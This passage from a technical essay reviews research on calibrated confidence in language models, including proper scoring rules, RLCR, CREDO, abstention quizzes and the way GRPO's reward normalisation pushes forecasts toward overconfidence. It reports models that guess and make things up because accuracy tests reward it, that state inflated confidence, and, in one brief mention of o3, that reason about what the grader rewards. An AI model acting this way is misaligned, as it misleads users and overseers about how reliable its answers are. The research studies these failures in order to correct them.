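A number that the model rarely writes therefore gets a very weak push, however good it is. Here is an invented case in which the answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model can write only three numbers:

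| Number | Probability, concentrated start | Average push | Probability, even start | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.98 | −0.0008 | 0.33 | −0.0094 |
| 70% | 0.01 | +0.0006 | 0.33 | +0.0114 |
| 50% | 0.01 | +0.0002 | 0.33 | −0.0019 |

The push towards the right number is about eighteen times stronger when the model starts with its probability spread evenly across the possible numbers than when it starts with most of it on "95%". Sampling makes learning even harder for the concentrated model. If it answers a question eight times, there is an 85% chance that it writes "95%" every time, and then the rewards provide no evidence that another number would have done better.

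It is tempting to blame all of this on sampling, but a model can learn to write confidence numbers without it. Once a program has checked the answer, it can compute the score of every number the model might have written. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses this to define a loss for a model that gives probability qᵢ to each whole number i from 0 to N:

loss = sum of qᵢ(y − i/N)² over all i

This is the model's expected Brier score over its own possible reports. Its slope equals the average policy gradient above with the sign reversed, so it removes the sampling noise but keeps the factor πᵢ (here qᵢ). In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, if "70%" is the target and the model gives it 1%, log loss pushes its logit up by 0.99. The push on numbers the model rarely writes is weak because the scores are averaged using the model's own probabilities, with or without sampling.

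### Why stated confidence collapses onto a few numbers

Released models do start out with their stated confidence concentrated at high values. Wang and colleagues collected ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high even for wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the method from the previous section that subtracts a Brier score from the correctness reward. Calibration error fell, but the model kept using very few distinct numbers for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder set of problems, than on MATH-500, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

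If the concentrated start is the obstacle, spreading out the numbers before reinforcement learning should help. To test this, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each training question and gave each response a target confidence. The target was halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own result, 1 or 0. They balanced the data so that every target appeared equally often, then trained the model on these targets with log loss. To avoid teaching bad reasoning, they trained on the confidence numbers of all responses but on the reasoning of the correct ones only. The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets from other subjects:

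| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Other subjects ECE | Other subjects AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Supervised targets | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Supervised targets, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The supervised start helped RLCR considerably, as the formula for the average push would suggest, and it also helped the four other confidence rewards tested. But the results count against the view that direct fitting is simply the better method. On mathematics, fitting alone and reward alone did about equally well. On other subjects, fitting alone made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than it had been before training, and reinforcement learning repaired this. RLCR also raised AUROC on both groups of tests without the supervised start,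 so concentration limits what a proper reward can achieve but does not stop it from working.

The choice of confidence scale matters less than one might expect. Rounding a belief to the nearest ten percentage points adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. When Wang and colleagues varied the format, RLCR alone had a mathematics ECE of 0.177 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.147 with the digits 0 to 9, and 0.141 with steps of either 0.05 or 0.01. A finer scale doesn't help a model that uses only a few of its values, and steps of 0.01 did better than steps of 0.05 only after the supervised start, with an ECE of 0.086 rather than 0.121.

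### Reading confidence from two tokens

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes to do without written numbers. Its method, CREDO (short for "confidence readout"), adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written an answer and an analysis of its own uncertainty, a program reads the probabilities of these two tokens and calculates

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

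If the model gives the high token 30% and the low token 10%, its confidence is 0.75. This number is differentiable, so CREDO trains it directly by squared error, while a policy gradient continues to train the text. The target for the confidence is halfway between the answer's result and the average result of eight attempts at the same question.

The paper gives two reasons for abandoning written numbers. One is the missing slope. The other is variance. If a model's written number varies between attempts, its average squared error is

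(average number − target)² + variance of the number

A model that writes "60%" half the time and "80%" the other half receives an average penalty 0.01 higher than one that always writes "70%". It can avoid this extra penalty by always writing the same number in the same situation. That would be harmless if different situations got different numbers, but in practice they mostly share a few numbers. On the mathematics tests, RLCR provided only 15 distinct confidence thresholds for deciding which answers to accept, while CREDO provided 372. In programming, the figures were 12 and 932. This collapse onto a few numbers was already visible in Qwen3-8B before this training, so the rewards preserved it more than they caused it.

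The main comparison trained Qwen3-8B on 9,500 problems in each domain, with three runs per method:

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Programming accuracy | Programming ECE | Programming AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.9% | 0.472 | 0.644 | 45.5% | 0.418 | 0.690 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

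CREDO's advantage in mathematics is large. In programming, the difference in ECE is smaller than the variation between CREDO's own runs, but it grew when the models were trained in one domain and tested in the other. After training on mathematics, the ECE on programming was 0.138 for CREDO and 0.228 for RLCR. After training on programming, the ECE on mathematics was 0.117 for CREDO and 0.170 for RLCR. Better confidence estimates also help in choosing which questions a model should answer. If each model answered only the half of the mathematics questions on which it was most confident, CREDO would be right 98.6% of the time and RLCR 95.2%.

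The researchers also replaced RLCR's sampled number with an average over the digits the model might have written, which removes most of the sampling noise. The Brier score stayed at 0.171 in mathematics and fell from 0.146 to 0.145 in programming. By the end of training, then, variance had almost no effect on RLCR's score, so it cannot explain why CREDO reached 0.086 in mathematics.

It is also unclear how much credit the direct gradient deserves, because CREDO changes several things at once. It gives more weight to answers whose result was far from the model's confidence, for instance, and without this weighting its ECE in mathematics rose from 0.094 to 0.122 in a single run. Three further variants, also with one run each, separate the parts:

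| Variant | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Programming ECE | Programming AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.052 | 0.869 |
| Average of written digits, trained directly | 0.251 | 0.671 | 0.180 | 0.724 |
| Two tokens, trained by reward only | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.187 | 0.818 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate classifier | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.125 | 0.832 |

The second row conflicts with the simple explanation, because that variant had a continuous confidence and a direct gradient but still did worse than RLCR. A gradient is apparently not enough if it passes through digits whose probabilities already have a strong pattern from earlier training.

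The third row probably isn't evidence that a reward cannot train the two tokens. Under the paper's formula, the reward for confidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and is the same whichever token the model then writes, so on average a policy gradient does not favour either token. We can therefore infer little from this variant's failure about what would happen if the reward depended on which token the model chose.

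The last row fits the deflationary view best. In that setup, the model received no reward for its confidence, and a small classifier was trained with log loss to predict whether the model's answers were right. In mathematics this came close to CREDO, so an ordinary statistical fit was enough to get good probabilities from the model.

Training can also apply a gradient directly to the answer probability. Yaldiz and colleagues' models gave nearly every decision a probability close to 1 after being trained for correctness. The researchers then added a term to reinforcement learning that adjusts the probability of the decision token. This lowered the ECE by up to 9 points and kept the accuracy gains.

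### A sampled reward with the Brier gradient

As the previous section mentioned, when the reward is correctness minus the current probability of the sampled answer, the average update improves the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* gives a short proof and credits the observation to the developer of a small open-source model. This result is a good reply to the sharp division between fitting and reward that the contrast between direct and sampled gradients seems to support.

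Let pₐ be the model's probability for answer a, and let yₐ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The model samples answer a with probability pₐ, so the average update is

sum of pₐ(yₐ − pₐ) ∇ln(pₐ)

= sum of (yₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ

= −½ ∇[sum of (yₐ − pₐ)²]

The second line follows because the gradient of ln(pₐ) is the gradient of pₐ divided by pₐ. The third applies the chain rule in reverse. The average update is half the gradient of the Brier score summed over all answers, in the direction that lowers the score. With two answers, the sum counts the same squared error twice, so half of it is the Brier score as defined at the start.

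Suppose a model gives answer A 90% and answer B 10%. The table shows the push on the log-odds of A for each answer it might sample:

| Which answer is right | Push if it samples A (90% of the time) | Push if it samples B (10% of the time) | Average push | Push from the Brier score directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.018 | +0.018 |
| B | −0.09 | −0.81 | −0.162 | −0.162 |

The last two columns agree, so sampling does not change the direction of training. But half of the average push comes from a draw that happens one time in ten. A short run that rarely samples B gets a poor estimate of the correction, and the estimate gets worse as the model becomes more certain.

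The same reply applies to stated confidence. The *ConfTuner* loss shows that the average policy gradient for a written number is the exact gradient of an expected Brier score. The best report is therefore the same under direct training and under an unbiased policy gradient with a proper reward. This does not show that the algorithms in common use are unbiased.

Direct training can also have weak gradients. CREDO's squared error has a slope of 2(c − t)c(1 − c) with respect to the difference between its two logits, where c is the confidence and t the target. If the confidence is 0.99 and the target is 0, the slope is only 0.02, compared with 0.99 under log loss. So pretraining is effective partly because it uses log loss.

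*Narrow Decision Models* adds a practical rule about when to sample. If a court office sends a document to one department, it learns whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been, so training has to rely on the results of choices. If the right department is known, the developers recommend scoring the whole distribution directly. A model that reasons before it answers falls in between, because developers have to sample its reasoning even when they can score every possible confidence number afterwards.

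### Noise in the outcome

Noise comes from the event itself as well as from sampling the report. Suppose a football team has a 70% chance of winning from some position, and a model forecasts either 60% or 70%. The 70% forecast scores better by 0.07 if the team wins and worse by 0.13 if it loses. On average, the honest forecast is ahead by 0.01, and it would take about 340 independent games for that lead to be two standard errors above zero.

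Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, ran into this difficulty when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast the winners of American football games in progress. Rewarding each forecast against the game's actual result failed, which they attribute to the noise in single results and to the policy gradient corrupting the model's written reasoning. So they rewarded forecasts against the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations, and stopped applying the gradient to the reasoning. The model became as well calibrated as the betting market when it forecast without reasoning first.

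This is a success for reinforcement learning with a proper reward, but a defender of the deflationary view could accept it, because Singh and colleagues estimated a frequency from data and trained the model to match it.

Training with log loss also relies on single outcomes, since each passage of text continues in only one way. This works in pretraining because there are trillions of tokens, and each one provides a correction to the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. A reinforcement run like the ones above has several thousand questions and a few attempts at each. This difference in the amount of information may explain much of the practical gap between the two kinds of training.

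### Whether a reward is ever a payment

One argument holds that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to a well-rewarded output. A model trained with RLCR might learn to reliably report low confidence after shaky derivations without considering its score. Selection for high reward does not imply a desire for reward, just as natural selection for having descendants did not produce people who care only about having descendants.

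This argument supports the claim that nobody is paid in pretraining, but it also weakens the contrast with reinforcement learning. If a reward is only a signal for adjusting parameters, then RLCR is also a kind of fitting, with noisier corrections. Scoring-rule theory would still predict the result, because whether the scoring rule is proper determines where the average correction reaches zero, even if nobody is trying to earn the score. The first view can therefore be right about which rewards produce calibrated reports even if it is wrong to describe models as receiving payment.

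Models trained with reward may sometimes reason about the reward itself. Language models learn about rewards and graders in pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about what a grader rewards if that reasoning leads to higher reward. The o3 experiments described earlier suggest that this happens to some extent, since a later version of the model depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A model that reasons this way would be closer than any base model to the forecaster in the theory.

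A payee who understands a proper scoring rule has a reason to report honestly on any new subject, but a fitted habit may work only on questions like those in training. RLCR's results look more like a habit, since the model's confidence barely changed between very hard and very easy sets of questions. But an honest reporter with poor information about its own chances of being right could have shown the same pattern, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

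The technical part of the objection is mostly about a difference of degree. Sampled rewards can train a model toward the same probabilities as direct gradients, and a better starting point or a less noisy target removes much of the difference. The objection to using base models as evidence is much stronger. Pretraining never gives a model both a belief to report and a reason to misreport it, so a calibrated base model cannot show that a proper payment would overcome such a reason.

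## Whether models respond to payments described in the prompt

A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance should report 70% under a strictly proper payment, but 100% if she is paid the probability she gave to the actual outcome. So if you tell her that the payment has changed from one to the other, she should change her report, even though her belief is the same. But if training has taught a language model to write "70%" after a certain kind of answer, it may keep writing "70%" whatever payment the prompt describes, because the description does not change the model's parameters.

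Describing a new payment in a trained model's prompt therefore tests, imperfectly, whether the model resembles the payee in the theory. A model may respond only because it is following an instruction, since the points in the prompt are usually imaginary. It may also fail to respond because it misjudges its chances of being right or cannot work out which reply earns the most points.

### The abstention quiz

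Most of these experiments let the model decline to answer instead of asking it for a probability. In the usual quiz, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering pays. A wrong answer costs 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9:

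| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering, t = 0.5 | Expected score from answering, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 0.70 | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| 0.90 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

A model that is 70% sure should answer in the first quiz and abstain in the second.

A single quiz shows only which side of t the model's confidence is on, but a range of quizzes can reward an exact number. Suppose the model states a confidence c, and a program answers on its behalf in every quiz with a threshold below c and abstains in the others. Give the quiz with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so that quizzes with large penalties count for less. The weights add up to 1 over all thresholds. The average score is then

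right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

This is the RLCR reward, correctness minus the Brier score. It also shows why a false report lowers the expected reward. If the model's confidence is 70% but it states 90%, the program enters it in all the quizzes with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and it loses points on average in each of them. These average losses add up to 0.04, the Brier penalty for being off by 0.2.

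Other weights give other scoring rules. Tan and colleagues prove that the average is strictly proper for any smooth weighting that is positive at every threshold and has a finite total up to any confidence below 1. Conversely, they prove that any smooth proper reward that never favours a deliberately wrong answer is a weighted sum of quizzes, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) weights all thresholds equally, which gives the reward from the earlier experiments, c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This reward penalises overconfidence heavily because a wrong answer can lose hundreds of points on quizzes with thresholds near 1. The paper uses it to grade models, not to train them. GPT-4o solved 11.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems and scored −5.06, though it could have scored 0 by stating zero confidence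 in every answer.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

When t is 0, a wrong answer loses no points and the quiz becomes an ordinary accuracy test. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such tests help explain why models still make things up. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has some chance of being right, so abstaining never gives the best expected score. Of the ten influential evaluations they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contained invented facts.

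This argument doesn't depend on a model having information about how it is scored. Developers use test scores to choose data, algorithms and which models to release, so they may unintentionally select for guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the prompt did not mention scoring, o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but with a penalty of one point per error it would average −0.56, compared with −0.05 for GPT-5-mini.

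The argument shows that accuracy tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from those tests. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though answering cautiously lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so the incentive to guess is evidently not overwhelming.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in each question, so that a cautious model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. When they told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini never to abstain, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered, down from 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. The description of the scoring changed GPT-5-mini's behavior a great deal, but it included a plain instruction to guess, which a model could follow without comparing expected scores.

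### Four frontier models under stated penalties

A better test is whether models adjust to the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first without mentioning scoring and then with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The instructions described the scoring as a reward for abstaining. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, abstaining earned 75% of the credit for a right answer, and a wrong answer earned nothing. This only shifts and rescales the scores, so the best decision is the same as with a penalty.

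They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives average scores, with and without this check:

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy with check, scoring not stated | Score with penalty of 1, not stated | Score with penalty of 1, stated | Score with penalty of 1, stated, with check |
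|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy in all four models but raised their scores once the penalty was stated and counted. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it.

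All four models also scored better under a 1-point penalty when the prompt stated it, which is some evidence that they used the information. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they adjusted far too little. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

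These scores cannot show whether the models failed to account for the penalty or overestimated their chances of being right. A model that mistakenly assigns its answer a 95% chance of being right should answer even when an error loses 9 points. Kalai and colleagues describe the negative scores as overconfidence, which fits the second explanation. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to know what probability the model assigns to its answer.

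### Decisions that ignore the model's own confidence

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. It compared each model's decisions to answer or abstain with the decisions its stated confidence would justify. As the penalty rose, abstention and stated confidence hardly changed. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

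The next table shows how four of the models scored on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The scores are scaled to the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that match stated confidence | Score from model's own decisions | Score if a program applies the threshold |
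|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Overconfidence cannot fully explain these losses. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 50%, yet it still answered most questions when the penalty called for more than 90% confidence. However, Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not be the belief behind its decision. The difference from the SimpleQA results may also reflect the instructions. Kalai and colleagues gave their models the confidence threshold directly, which is easier to use than a penalty from which the model has to calculate the threshold.

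Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide evidence that models use some internal form of confidence when they decide whether to abstain. They measured the confidence of GPT-4o and three open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with abstention as a fifth option. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also adjusted the internal activations associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they raised confidence this way and more when they lowered it.

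When told to abstain below a stated confidence, the models abstained more as that threshold rose, but they did not apply it accurately. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, so if one of them is right, the most likely option must have a probability of at least 25%, and GPT-4o should not have abstained on any question. It seems to have treated the mention of a threshold partly as a general warning to be careful.

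### Wording and stakes in small open models

Moon tested this possibility directly by varying the threshold and the wording separately. The main tests used 12 open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which were three training stages of four model families, on 500 factual questions. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues. Others added a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models abstained, including three from a further set of eight:

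| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With added line, t = 0.5 | With added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |

Raising the penalty from 1 point to 9 barely changed how often the models abstained, but adding one line to the prompt changed it a lot. A researcher who tested only the prompt with the added line at t = 0.9 would have seen 92% abstention and might have concluded that the models responded strongly to the penalty.

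A model that abstains on nearly everything at both thresholds may be acting consistently on a far too pessimistic belief that nearly all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right. Without the added line, however, the 12 models abstained slightly less on average when the penalty for errors was higher, which no fixed belief can explain. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

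Moon also supplied the probability, so the models did not have to estimate it. Moon showed each model its own answer, the chance that it was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.04. They scored 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer and gave only the abstract choice. Some models may have relied on their own view of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the low score may not be purely a failure to apply the rule.

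Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when given the probability and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but in the table both hardly adjusted their abstention on ordinary questions. So a model may be able to work out which choice a payment favours, yet not do this when deciding whether to answer. These models are much smaller than the leading systems, and in three model families the larger model used the stated probability better. The results are therefore strong evidence about small open models but weak evidence about frontier models, which adjusted at least somewhat in the SimpleQA experiment.

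### Training a model to follow the stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for answering only when confidence exceeds a stated threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to do this on mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a random threshold, stated it in the prompt, and used the quiz score as the reward. The model learned to abstain more often, but its abstention rate was about the same at every threshold, including t = 0, where it should always have guessed.

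They then stopped stating a threshold and had the model write a confidence, which a program could later compare with any threshold. The reward was the average quiz score derived above, as in RLCR. The table gives results on 100 very hard mathematics problems and on SimpleQA, although all the training was on mathematics. The calibration error is a smoothed version of the ECE.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error | Mathematics AUROC | SimpleQA calibration error | SimpleQA AUROC |
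|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Trained on averaged quiz | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The trained model separated its right answers from its wrong ones in mathematics better than GPT-5 did, although it was much less accurate. The model writes the same confidence whatever the stakes, and the program makes the decision, so this result is not evidence that the model responds to payments.

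In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found that a single model can learn to follow the threshold in its prompt. They traced the earlier failure mainly to the way GRPO divides rewards by their spread. If half the attempts at a problem are wrong and half abstain, this division makes the update the same whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training so that the largest penalties would not dominate.

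With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight sets of questions. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. On competition mathematics, it also kept abstaining more as the threshold rose to 0.95, although training had used thresholds only up to 0.90. On a version of SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the accuracy of a larger model's answers fell short of the threshold by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same shortfall as after ordinary training on correctness.

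This model responds to a payment described in its prompt, but a fitted habit could produce the same behavior if training covered nearly every threshold. A more revealing test would change how the prompt describes the payment. Moon ran one on a different model, OLMo 3 7B, after supervised training on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At the untrained threshold of 0.75, the model answered only 1% of the questions. When the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words, it answered more than 90%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered less often as the threshold rose, but the same request for brevity again made it answer nearly everything. An agent that wanted points would not guess more just because it was asked for a short reply, so the trained behavior looks much more like a habit tied to particular wording.

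### People who hear how they will be paid

Even people, who do want to be paid, don't always respond to a described payment as the theory predicts. Economists have a version of the Brier score, the binarized scoring rule, in which a person's chance of winning a fixed prize is 1 minus her Brier score. Since she can only win the prize or not, even someone who dislikes risk should report her true belief.

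Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining this payment to subjects increased false reports, which tended towards the middle of the scale. A subject who believes 70% and reports 50%, for example, lowers her chance of winning by only 4 percentage points. But this small loss alone would not explain why subjects reported more truthfully when they knew less about the payment.

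People can want a prize and still misunderstand how to win it, so a model's poor response to a described payment does not prove that no agent is trying to earn it. The human result does not suggest that models fail for the same reason, though. The subjects reported probabilities, while most of the models chose whether to answer. The explanation changed the subjects' reports, but a higher penalty hardly changed what the small open models did. A closer comparison would give a model a known probability, ask the model to report it, and describe the Brier payment in only half of the prompts.

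## How the training algorithm can undo a proper payment

Properness depends only on the payment, so the training algorithm can still undo the incentive to report truthfully. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm subtracts an average from the rewards, and often rescales them, before it changes the model's parameters. If these steps alter the balance between the reward for a good forecast and the penalty for a bad one, training can move the model away from the report that would earn the most.

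On this view, when a model becomes overconfident under a proper reward, the cause may be the update rule rather than the reward. To find out which, an experimenter has to keep the reward fixed and change the algorithm.

### One reward and four update rules

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) compared four update rules, using the log score as the reward for each. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. RLOO draws several responses to the same question and subtracts from each one's reward the average reward of the others. Standard GRPO also draws several responses, but it subtracts the average reward of the whole group, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The fourth rule was GRPO without this division.

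The first task used a toy model and no language. It had 10,000 questions, randomly assigned to 20 categories. Each category had a true chance of "yes" between 0 and 1, and the answer to each question was drawn using its category's chance. The model saw the category and reported one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99.

The second task used Qwen3-4B and data from a real experiment in which biologists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes one at a time. Each prompt named a gene and listed 15 marker genes that described a pattern of gene activity. The model had to give the chance, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the named gene would strongly affect the pattern. The correct answer was yes in half the cases, and the model was tested on genes it had not trained on.

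| Update rule | Toy task ECE | Toy task AUROC | Gene task ECE | Gene task AUROC | Gene task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here counts any forecast above 50% as a "yes", so it doesn't depend on calibration, and it hardly differs between the rules. In the toy task, standard GRPO ended up reporting 99% for every category with a true chance above one half and 1% for every category below it. The true chances above one half average about 75%, so a report of 99% is off by about 0.24, which is the ECE in the table.

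These algorithms also limit how much the model can change when they reuse a batch of responses for several updates. Bereket and Leskovec found that this limit made almost no difference to calibration. With ten updates per batch, the three well-calibrated rules had an ECE of at most 0.008 in the toy task, and standard GRPO stayed at 0.239.

On the gene task, the reward that standard GRPO earned on held-out questions began to fall early in training. The researchers kept training to see where the model would settle, so a developer who had stopped at the best point would have seen a smaller error than 0.292. The falling reward still matters because it shows that less extreme forecasts would have earned more. A forecaster trying to earn the log score would have moved toward them, but training made the model's forecasts more extreme.

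### Why dividing by the spread favours overconfidence

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and half of a group's responses forecast 70% while the other half forecast 90%. All of them face the same outcome. The table shows the push on the 90% forecast under the log score, before and after division by the spread:

| Outcome | Chance | Push without division | Push with division |
|---|---|---|---|
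| Event happens | 0.7 | +0.126 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −0.549 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.077 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the rare large penalty outweighs the frequent small gain, and training makes the 90% forecast less likely, as it should. The division scales the gain and the penalty to the same size, so training makes the 90% forecast more likely just because the event happens more often than not.

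Bereket and Leskovec give an approximation for large groups. Let p be the true chance, σ₁ the spread of the group's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ the spread if it does not. Then

average push ≈ p × (reward if it happens − group average)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (reward if it does not − group average)/σ₀

They used simulations to study how this changes as the forecasts become more concentrated. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it starts from their formula. Dividing the two terms by different spreads has the same effect as replacing the true odds, p/(1 − p), with

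effective odds = p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁

If the forecasts cluster closely around some value c, the spread of the rewards is proportional to the slope of the log score at c. The slope is 1/c if the event happens and −1/(1 − c) if it does not, so σ₀/σ₁ is about c/(1 − c), and

effective odds = p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

For a model whose forecasts already cluster at the correct 0.7, the effective odds are therefore the square of the true odds. The update rewards the model as if the event had a chance of 0.845. Once the forecasts have moved there, the target has moved further:

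| Forecasts cluster at | Effective odds | Chance the update aims for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 | 0.845 |
| 0.845 | (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7 | 0.927 |
| 0.927 | (0.7/0.3)⁴ = 29.6 | 0.967 |

Each step multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. Real training moves more gradually, but in the same direction, until it reaches the highest available report. If the true chance is below one half, the multiplier is below 1 and the forecasts fall towards zero. This fits the reports of 1% and 99% in the toy task.

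The calculation gives the same result for any smooth, strictly proper score. A forecaster who believes the probability is c must have nothing to gain from reporting a slightly higher number, so her gain if the event happens, times c, must equal her loss if it does not, times 1 − c. At a report of 70%, the slope of the penalty must therefore be 0.7/0.3 times the slope of the reward. This imbalance stops an honest forecaster from going higher, and dividing by the spread removes it. For a tight cluster of forecasts, the result is a payment proportional to the probability placed on the outcome, which is the improper payment from the first section.

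Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in simulations with the Brier score and suspected that it occurs with strictly proper rules in general. The calculation supports their suspicion when forecasts are tightly clustered. When forecasts are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₀ and σ₁ are equal and the bias disappears, as it did in their simulations. So a training run can look unbiased at first and become biased only as the model's forecasts begin to cluster.

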